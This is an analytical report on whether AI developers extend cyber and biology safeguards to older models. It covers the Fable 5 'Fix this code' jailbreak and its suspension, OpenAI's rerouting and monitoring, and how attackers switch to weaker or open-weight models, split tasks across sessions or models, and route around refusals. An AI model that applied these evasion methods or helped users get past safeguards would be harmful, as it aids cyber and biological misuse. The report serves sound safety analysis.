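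According to Scott, the researcher reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty program and received only automated replies. Begeek also reports that Anthropic apparently gave no real answer. Neither mentions a public explanation from Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the company disputes the finding, accepts the weakness on an older model or plans to fix it.

Many people could be affected. Scott puts Opus 4.6's traffic at roughly 1.17 million API requests on a single day in August. In November, Dubach (2026) listed it as a legacy model that Anthropic would not retire before 5 February 2027.

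Anthropic can't fix Opus 4.6's refusal training without releasing a new snapshot, but it could put a text classifier in front of the existing snapshot. Direct requests should be easier to catch than the disguised attacks that Anthropic's biology classifiers have to detect, although the filter would probably also block some legitimate requests from romance novelists.

### OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-4o conversations

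The best-documented case of an older model receiving a later safeguard involves people in distress. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. It then restored GPT-4o for paying ChatGPT users after many of them objected, some because they had become attached to its warmer style. That same August, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o.

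On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The change would apply whichever model the user had selected, including GPT-4o.

By the end of the month, users had noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Many were angry, because they were paying to use GPT-4o. They complained that OpenAI was switching them without clear notice, sometimes over messages that were merely emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system decided message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

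Rerouting did not change GPT-4o's weights, and users who never wrote anything sensitive would not have noticed a difference. Other users no longer reliably got the model they had chosen.

OpenAI could move a distressed user to a newer model because it expected that model to respond more carefully. The same approach doesn't work for cyber misuse, because a more capable model could make things worse if someone is trying to hack a bank.

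The announcement also concerned ChatGPT, the product OpenAI had changed. A company that had built its own chatbot on GPT-4o through the API was using the same model outside that product.

### OpenAI's cyber safeguards

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, whose top two levels are High and Critical. Its models' scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. In response, OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels", according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

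This commitment covers only new models, so it did not require OpenAI to change how it treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was already available to customers.

OpenAI also said it might respond to unsafe activity by blocking the output, taking action against the user, or choosing to "route prompts to safer or less capable models", according to SC Media. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. When its systems flagged a request as possible cyber misuse, they routed it to GPT-5.2 instead.

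GPT-5.2, the older model, could still decline a request under its own training, but OpenAI can't have applied the new rule to it in the same form, because it received the rerouted requests. An attacker using GPT-5.2 from the start would have noticed no difference. OpenAI evidently thought GPT-5.2 was too weak for this to matter much.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* describes every model before GPT-6 Astra as having been rated High, but this is probably loose wording. If GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model rated High, the models before it were not, unless OpenAI raised their ratings later.

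In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test and Astra had shown signs of reaching Critical, OpenAI promised stricter controls for what OpenAI called "higher-capability models". It gave the details eleven days later in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which sets three different boundaries:

- **Training and evaluation.** OpenAI requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model has "Sol capability or higher". Sol is GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released.
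- **All tool use by Astra.** OpenAI added this requirement on 7 August, when it determined that Astra might be at the Critical level.
- **Security of research systems.** The strictest rules cover work involving Astra or specialized cyber models. They also cover all other cyber-related work, whichever model does it.

OpenAI's monitoring starts with activation classifiers, which do the same job as activation probes and check the model's internal state at every token. They pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorized access and similar behavior. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes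 that the alert is false.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute required for whatever it covers. That alone gives OpenAI a reason not to monitor models below some level of capability. OpenAI would probably also need to train new first-stage detectors for each older model it added, as Anthropic would with its probes.

OpenAI's rule uses GPT-5.6 Sol's capability as its threshold, which has an advantage for older models over a cutoff date. The rule still applies if OpenAI trains or tests Sol further after newer models exist, while a small new model weaker than Sol would be exempt. But the rule covers OpenAI's own work, and it mainly targets models that misbehave rather than customers who misuse them. In the post, OpenAI sets no equivalent requirement for customers' use of Sol or earlier models.

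In November OpenAI published a broader account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which treats models released to the public as a separate stage, with protections against both misuse and misalignment. The account also covers a new emergency control, Control Room, which can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI built Control Room into the infrastructure that runs its models, so it doesn't depend on each research team adding an off switch. OpenAI describes it as a tool for research, but the same design would suit customer-facing safeguards on both old and new models.

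### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic's biology classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring both use a capability cut-off. This ties the burden on customers to the danger, at least if the developer has estimated the model's ability accurately. But one model can then be well protected in one area and poorly in another. Opus 4.6 has the stronger biology protections, but its cyber blocks are uncertain, and it reportedly wrote explicit material for anyone who asked. Calling such a model safe or unsafe as a whole would be misleading.

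OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-4o depended on the product. The company protected the people most likely to confide in a chatbot, who were using ChatGPT, and left business customers with more predictable behavior. The weakness is that people can still reach the same model another way. Laws can also set boundaries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with models covered by the EU's AI Act and uses legal thresholds for computing power, which the company's Preparedness Framework does not.

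Whether a Claude model has cyber blocks depends mostly on its release date, and OpenAI's promise about "each new model" follows the same rule. This rule is the easiest to run because the developer tests the safeguard and the model together, and nothing stops working for existing customers. But it is also the hardest to defend on risk grounds when two consecutive models have similar abilities.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly confirmed adding a new real-time block on cyber misuse to a model it had already replaced. If only newer models get a safeguard, the older ones go without it until the developer retires them. If Opus 4.6 has no cyber blocks, then by the time it is retired it will have been on sale for at least nine and a half months alongside a successor that has them.

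## Why was Claude Fable 5 given a stricter classifier when older models could do the same?

In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier for Claude Fable 5, then its newest public model, to block one jailbreak. Anthropic's tests showed that several older models could do what the jailbreak had got Fable 5 to do. Those models stayed on sale, and Anthropic has not announced any new filter for them.

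### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, found a way past the safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called administration officials that evening or the next morning, and that officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners.

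The export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models were unaffected.

According to another Fortune report (2026), the Amazon researchers' technique was to type "Fix this code". The report cites Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's findings. Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities in the code and, in one case, also wrote a demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the vulnerabilities it had seen minor and previously known.

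The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists reported concerns about unauthorized Chinese access. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5's return for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with the new classifier.

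### Which other models could do it?

During the suspension, Anthropic tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models, including two from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

| Task from the report | Models that Anthropic names as able to do it |
|---|---|
| Find the same vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7, among others |
| Write the one exploit demonstration | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

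Every model that Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, even the small, cheap Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic doesn't name Haiku 4.5 among the models that found the vulnerabilities, and finding them may be harder than writing the demonstration.

Anthropic ran this test itself while it was trying to get its best product back on the market. Its announcement doesn't give the prompts or the number of attempts each model needed.

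According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes this verdict to Anthropic. The verdict concerns how hard the safeguards are to break, and Anthropic doesn't claim that CAISI repeated the comparison with other models.

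Moussouris supports Anthropic's description of the technique. She told Axios that the Amazon researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She had read the report, but Anthropic chose her to do so.

### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, Fable 5 may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

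The stricter classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained before the suspension that Fable 5 was too restrictive. At launch, Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and it didn't update that figure when the model returned.

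In Claude's apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 by default. This is odd, because Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Someone who typed the Amazon prompt into Fable 5 in July might have got much the same answer from Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's own cyber blocks might have stopped the exploit demonstration, but they were probably less likely to stop a request to find and fix flaws.

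On launch day, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* said Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 would hand over to it. That is roughly right for difficult hacking but was wrong for this task.

### Why Fable 5's safety margin was wider

Fable 5's unusually wide safety margin does more than catch ambiguous requests: it also limits the damage from a jailbreak.

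Cyber requests can be thought of as a line running from harmless to harmful, with the classifier blocking everything past a certain point. A minor jailbreak gets an attacker slightly past that point. This is dangerous if the developer has set the point right where harmful requests begin, but if the developer has left a wide margin, the attacker reaches only more requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic says that the Amazon technique and every other Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June got no further than this margin.

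How much a margin is worth therefore depends on what lies beyond it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compares the underlying model with Opus 4.8 when safeguards are off:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known vulnerability from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Crash a fully patched program, or do worse to it (OSS-Fuzz) | 80.0% | 61.5% |
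| Gain the ability to write to a program's memory, or better (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Build a full working exploit from known Firefox crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The two models are fairly similar at reproducing known flaws but differ greatly at turning flaws into working attacks. The Amazon researchers mostly got Fable 5 to find flaws, and the one exploit it demonstrated was simple enough for Haiku 4.5 to produce. So Anthropic's comparison and its claim that Fable 5 is unusually dangerous can both be true.

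Some independent evidence supports that claim. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts. Mythos 5 also did better than GPT-5.5 on expert-level hacking tasks. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks would presumably be harder to attack.

The wide margin also let Anthropic release Fable 5 sooner. Anthropic could have waited for a more precise filter, but it preferred to offer the model's other abilities immediately and accept complaints about false positives. This reason doesn't apply to an older model like Opus 4.8. Customers already had access to it, so a wider margin would only have given them more false positives.

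### Did older models get the new classifier?

Anthropic has published nothing to suggest that it added the stricter classifier to older models. It announced the classifier as a change to Fable 5, and its help pages on verified access and on cyber safeguards for Opus and Sonnet don't mention adding it to other models.

Anthropic probably did not add the classifier to Opus 4.8. If it had, Opus 4.8 would have blocked many of the requests that Fable 5 passed to it, and the fallback would have been nearly pointless. Anthropic tells users in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that Opus should give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests that Fable 5 blocks.

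There is better evidence about the classifiers that Fable 5 had at launch, because Anthropic put nearly the same protection on a test version of Opus 4.8. According to the *System Card*, Anthropic used the same text classifier and trained a new activation probe for Opus 4.8 on the same data. It then invited the public to attack this version, so that they could test the protection without access to Fable 5. Participants made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task, but no universal jailbreak.

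Ordinary customers got a version of Opus 4.8 with much weaker safeguards. Anthropic measured the difference with an automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without refusing. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and it could go back and try another approach when blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. These results show that Anthropic had a much stronger filter working on Opus 4.8 and chose not to give it to customers. Some tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, so the 57% rate doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 would carry out 57% of serious attacks.

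In describing the same experiment in its launch post, Anthropic says that "Opus 4.6 does not have blocking cyber safeguards". By June, therefore, Anthropic had not extended to Opus 4.6 the blocks it introduced with Opus 4.7 in April. The blocks that users reported in February must have come from something else, or from a filter that Anthropic later removed. Anthropic's July help page described blocks on Opus and Sonnet models in general, which was too broad unless it had added blocks to Opus 4.6 since June.

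Anthropic also began requiring customers to let it keep their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, so that it could look for new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. The rule covers future models of similar or greater ability, but not older models.

### Was this inconsistent?

Anthropic says on its help page that its safeguards "are built to match the capabilities of a model". On this view, older models need less protection because they are less capable. Suppose someone gives the same large codebase to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and asks each to fix it. Opus 4.8 can reveal only the flaws it is able to find. Fable 5 might reveal one that no other public model could, and a classifier that reads the request can't tell in advance which kind of flaw the code contains. The same request is therefore riskier on the stronger model, even if it turned up nothing special in Amazon's test.

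The US government seems to have reasoned similarly. An administration official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

The opposing argument is that if finding these vulnerabilities was dangerous enough to justify taking Fable 5 offline for everyone, it was also dangerous on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An attacker who wanted those particular flaws lost nothing when Fable 5 went offline, and blocking the technique on Fable 5 afterwards made little difference as long as other models would still find them.

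Anthropic could remove this inconsistency by filtering the older models too, or by not adding the stricter classifier to Fable 5. The people who pointed out the inconsistency in June mostly wanted the second option. Anthropic argued that the government's standard would essentially halt all new model releases if it applied to everyone. Moussouris said all AI models need to be able to help defenders in exactly this way.

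Anthropic's capability argument explains the launch safeguards better than it explains the June classifier. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should block aims to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find the rest. Its own tests showed that other models could also find the vulnerabilities found with the Amazon technique. Anthropic may have blocked the technique as an extra margin of safety, or as a concession to get the export controls lifted. The export controls probably played a part, although Anthropic hasn't said so.

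The government's worry was more reasonable than Anthropic's account suggests, because one bypass can be a warning of others. According to the *System Card*, UK AI Security Institute testers took only a few hours to get answers to single offensive questions despite the launch safeguards. About two days later, they could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably a whole one. Officials who learned that an ordinary request had got past the same safeguards could reasonably ask what else would. But this worry applies only to models with dangerous abilities, so it gives little reason to put Fable 5's classifier on Haiku 4.5.

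The capability argument supports a lighter filter on older models, but it doesn't show that a model as capable as Opus 4.6 should have no real-time cyber filter.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic had concluded that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. An update on 7 August cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85%. Fable 5 now helps users with lab results, symptoms and coursework, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic did not say how many dangerous requests the narrower classifier misses.

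The weaker model that handles blocked biology requests is now Claude Opus 5, but blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also send their flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 does this less often than Fable 5, and that Anthropic intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. Counting Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, four newer models now rely on Opus 4.8 for these requests, so its safeguards matter more than they would if it were just an old model that some customers hadn't replaced.

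In biology, Anthropic has closely followed its rule of matching safeguards to capability. Opus 5 kept safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's because Anthropic judged it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Anthropic gave the more capable Opus 5.5 classifiers similar to Fable 5's and left Opus 5's safeguards unchanged.

The cyber rules are harder to explain. Anthropic tells customers they can use Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to scan source code for vulnerabilities, which is close to what the Amazon researchers did with Fable 5, even though it calls Opus 5.5 its "most capable cyber model yet". Anthropic hasn't explained why it treated Fable 5 differently. It may have become better at separating scanning from exploitation since June, or, to bring Fable 5 back, it may have blocked more than it thought necessary.

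## Does protecting an older model prevent misuse?

A filter on an older model can block a request without preventing the attack, because the sender may try the same thing on another model. The value of adding a safeguard to an older model depends mostly on how often blocked users give up rather than switch models.

### Attackers only need a model that is good enough

If several models can do the job, an attacker's sensible choice is the one with the weakest safeguards, even if it isn't the most capable. On this argument, a developer that puts a strong filter on its newest model but not on a slightly older one prevents very little misuse, because attackers will use the older one.

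Much of the cybercrime Anthropic has caught doesn't seem to need the best model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September threat report, describes spies, extortion gangs and lone activists who attacked dozens of organizations. Some of them used Claude to find new software flaws, but Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and used Claude to do work that would previously have required a team.

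As O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023, better tools can also make a model more dangerous after its release. To attack a network, a model needs software that runs its commands, returns the results and keeps notes between sessions. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had built such a system. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen similar systems in every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download much of the software in public packages such as PentAGI. A developer that tested a model before these packages existed may have underestimated how dangerous it could become. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of the attackers' progress came from this software and how much from newer models.

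### Which models did attackers use?

The September report covers December 2025 to August 2026. All but one of its cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the Fable or Mythos class. The exception was a case of illicit distillation, in which a company secretly collects the outputs of another company's model to train its own.

This looks like strong evidence that attackers avoid well-protected models, but there are other explanations.

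Release dates explain much of this. The public could use Fable 5 for only about 65 of the 274 days in the period, and could never use Mythos. Several of the cases happened before Fable 5 existed, including an activist's spring campaign against European political parties and most of the biology cases.

The report also covers only the most notable cases that Anthropic found, so it leaves out anyone who misused Fable 5 without getting caught. However, the 30-day retention rule for its traffic should have made misuse easier to find on Fable 5 than on older models.

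Price probably matters less than it seems, because several groups used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers and paid nothing. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Attackers who pay for their own access might still prefer a cheaper model, but the report has no evidence on this.

There is direct evidence for the effect of safeguards in two cases.

The first involves Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading US models. Its researchers turned public data on vulnerabilities into practice challenges and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's cyber safeguards hindered them, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to Opus 4.6 and another US company's top model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

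Anthropic had said in June that Opus 4.6 had no blocking cyber safeguards, so this is a clear example of someone moving to a less protected older model. But Zhipu used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other company's model. A filter on Opus 4.6 might have prevented Zhipu from using it as a grader, but the other model could still have supplied the solutions.

In the second case, a researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its services spent several weeks planning experiments to adapt a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals. All the researcher's exchanges were with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. According to Leong, Anthropic restricted suspicious accounts to these models, but Anthropic's explanation is that the classifiers on its stronger models blocked this kind of work.

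Anthropic regards this as a partial success. It judged that the two models gave mostly clerical help, such as data analysis and study planning, and that a stronger model would have helped much more. Still, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them. When Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, so retiring one lightly protected model had little effect while another was available.

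The report contains less evidence about older models than its list of model names suggests. Some of the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models were new at the time, and the cyber case studies don't identify which version each group used. In one biology case, someone used the recently released Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus. The report therefore shows that some people switch models when they run into a strong filter, but not that attackers generally prefer old models.

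### Open-weight models are only months behind

The main objection to filtering an older model is that a blocked attacker can switch to another model or tool. Other hosted models could get filters too, but downloaded copies of open-weight models can't.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how good these alternatives are at hacking. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier hosted ones:

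| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short hacking tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Long attack on a simulated company network | Similar to Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of one full-length attempt at the long attack | About $46 | About $1.19 |

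The same attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

The short tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts per task. The long attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it.

AISI summarizes the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro lagged further on the long attack, where it did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it didn't try to maximize their performance.

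The safeguards barely slowed AISI's tests. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mainly ones that involved reverse-engineering a program, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

A stronger open-weight model soon followed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July and whose weights it planned to publish by 27 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the long attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished it in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

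These results would have limited the value of a filter on Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had extended its new cyber blocks to that model on 16 April 2026, the day it released Opus 4.7, attackers could have downloaded GLM-5.2 by the end of June, which was about as good as Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks. The filter would have stayed useful against longer attacks, because GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 only as far as step 11 and then stalled. But Kimi K3 got further, and Opus 4.6 will remain on sale until at least February 2027, so for most of the time it was in place, the filter might have blocked things that attackers could do with a model they could download for free.

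The strongest hosted models may keep their lead for longer. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks. If open models still can't do this when today's best hosted models are older, filters on those hosted models will prevent much more harm than a filter on Opus 4.6 would.

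### Why do attackers still want hosted models?

People go to a lot of trouble to use Claude, which is strange if the open models are this close. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. Biologists in countries without access to Claude used a service that disguised their traffic as American. They could have used an open model without that effort, so they presumably found the hosted models considerably better for their work. AISI's tests may miss some of the difference, such as how well a model writes a grant application.

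But Anthropic can only see people who are still trying to use Claude. Someone who got one refusal in June and downloaded GLM-5.2 would hardly appear in its data, so the September report probably understates how often people switch to other models.

### Using several models together

An attacker can split a job between two models. A strong, well-protected model handles the parts that look innocent, and a weaker model with few safeguards handles the parts that a filter would catch, so neither developer sees the whole plan.

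In rough terms, the service that the biologists used had a fallback that sent a request to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse it. The service's developers later wrote an automated test that failed if one of these requests reached Claude. Unlike Anthropic's own fallback, which uses a less capable model, this one used a model that was more likely to comply.

Others divided the work among several models for practical reasons. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to write to victims, a smaller model to suggest replies for their human staff, and an image model for profile pictures. The activist who targeted political parties used AI agents to check findings from different models. These are selected cases from one developer, so they don't show how common it is to combine models or how much doing so adds to the harm.

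A filter on an older model leaves an attacker with one fewer model to use for the risky part of such a job. If an open-weight model can do that part, the attacker loses very little. The filter matters more if the risky part is also the hardest, because then a weak model won't be enough.

Attackers can also split a job across sessions with the same model, as an Iranian group did while building malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group broke the work into small pieces. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would have the same weakness on an older model.

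### Delay, detection and lost accounts

Even if most attackers eventually find another model, a filter can slow them down, reveal what they are doing and get their accounts closed.

A delay of a few months is useful if defenders use it to fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Help Net Security reports that partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for defenders, used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026.

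The time available seems to be shrinking, though. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days, instead of 90, after telling the software's maintainers. Anthropic's reason is that when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

A classifier can also alert the developer to a problem larger than the request it blocks. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier had also blocked all the related exchanges, but Anthropic investigated because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It discovered the service described above, which had dozens of life-science researchers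 as users. Without a classifier on the model, Anthropic might never have investigated.

The developer could get this benefit without blocking anything, by running the classifier on an older model only to flag suspicious conversations for review. Honest customers wouldn't notice false positives. Attackers would have no reason to leave, so investigators could learn more about them, but the model would keep answering them in the meantime. This is a serious problem if the model is very capable, and a much smaller one if it adds little to what attackers can already get.

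Detection often leads to a ban. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, found through automated safeguards and investigations, and used what it learned to improve its classifiers and probes. A ban can be a real setback for one person with one account. It does less to organized groups:

- The operator of the biologists' service was back within days.
- Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of illicit distillation, had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one pool. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool.
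- Attackers with stolen keys are using somebody else's account, so closing it hurts the victim too.

A ban also can't undo help the model has already given. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed his account.

### An example with invented numbers

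Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse an older model, and a new filter blocks 90% of them. That leaves 100 successful attempts and 900 blocked ones. How many of the 900 has the filter really prevented? It depends on how many succeed with another model or tool:

| Blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere | Number that succeed elsewhere | Number prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 180 |
| 20% | 180 | 720 |

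All of these numbers are invented. The calculation is:

prevented = attempts × share blocked × (1 − share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere)

The same filter prevents four times as much misuse in the second row as in the first. Improving the filter makes much less difference. Blocking 99% of attempts instead of 90% would only raise the number prevented in the first row from 180 to 198.

Unfortunately, the share that succeeds elsewhere is also the hardest number to find out. AISI measured what open models can do but didn't measure how attackers respond to a refusal. Anthropic can sometimes see an attacker leave, as Zhipu did, but usually can't see whether they succeeded with another model. Even the 90% figure may be too high for a determined attacker, given how often Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8's default safeguards.

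The prevented attempts also differ in how much harm they would have done. A filter on an older model still blocks people who don't know how to switch models or can't be bothered, and people whose task is too hard for any alternative. The second group is probably more dangerous, but it shrinks as open models catch up, so the filter would then mostly stop casual and unskilled users. Stopping them prevents less harm than stopping a spy agency, but more than it used to, since Anthropic's cases include individuals who used AI to run campaigns that until recently would have needed a skilled team.

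### Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale

Developers have started to write the idea of substitution into formal ratings. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on. A trick that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
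- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

Anthropic adds up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if the problem has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

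Under this rule, the jailbreak in Anthropic's Log4Shell example would have been serious in December 2021 but rates CJS-0 now because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic designed the scale for jailbreaks, but the reasoning also applies to an older model with no filter. An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak to misuse such a model, so it would score highly for discoverability and probably for breadth. How serious the missing filter is then depends on capability gain. For short hacking tasks, Opus 4.6 offered some gain when it came out in February 2026 but little or none once people could download GLM-5.2, so its missing filter became less serious on this scale without any change by Anthropic.

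The scale also weakens the argument about better tools. A package like PentAGI can make an old Claude model more dangerous than it was at release. But if attackers can connect the same package to an open-weight model, the old Claude model may give them no greater advantage than before.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI according to Business Standard's *Explained*, has since adopted a similar approach. It released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework scores four similar components from zero to three and treats capability gain as the most important. Its baseline also moves as other models improve. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that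 developers should still deal with it through their ordinary policies. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### What if every developer reasons this way?

Suppose three companies each sell an older model, all equally good at hacking, and no open-weight model can match them. Each company decides that adding a filter would be pointless because attackers would use the other two models. Each is right if it acts alone, but if all three added filters, attackers would have no equally good model without one.

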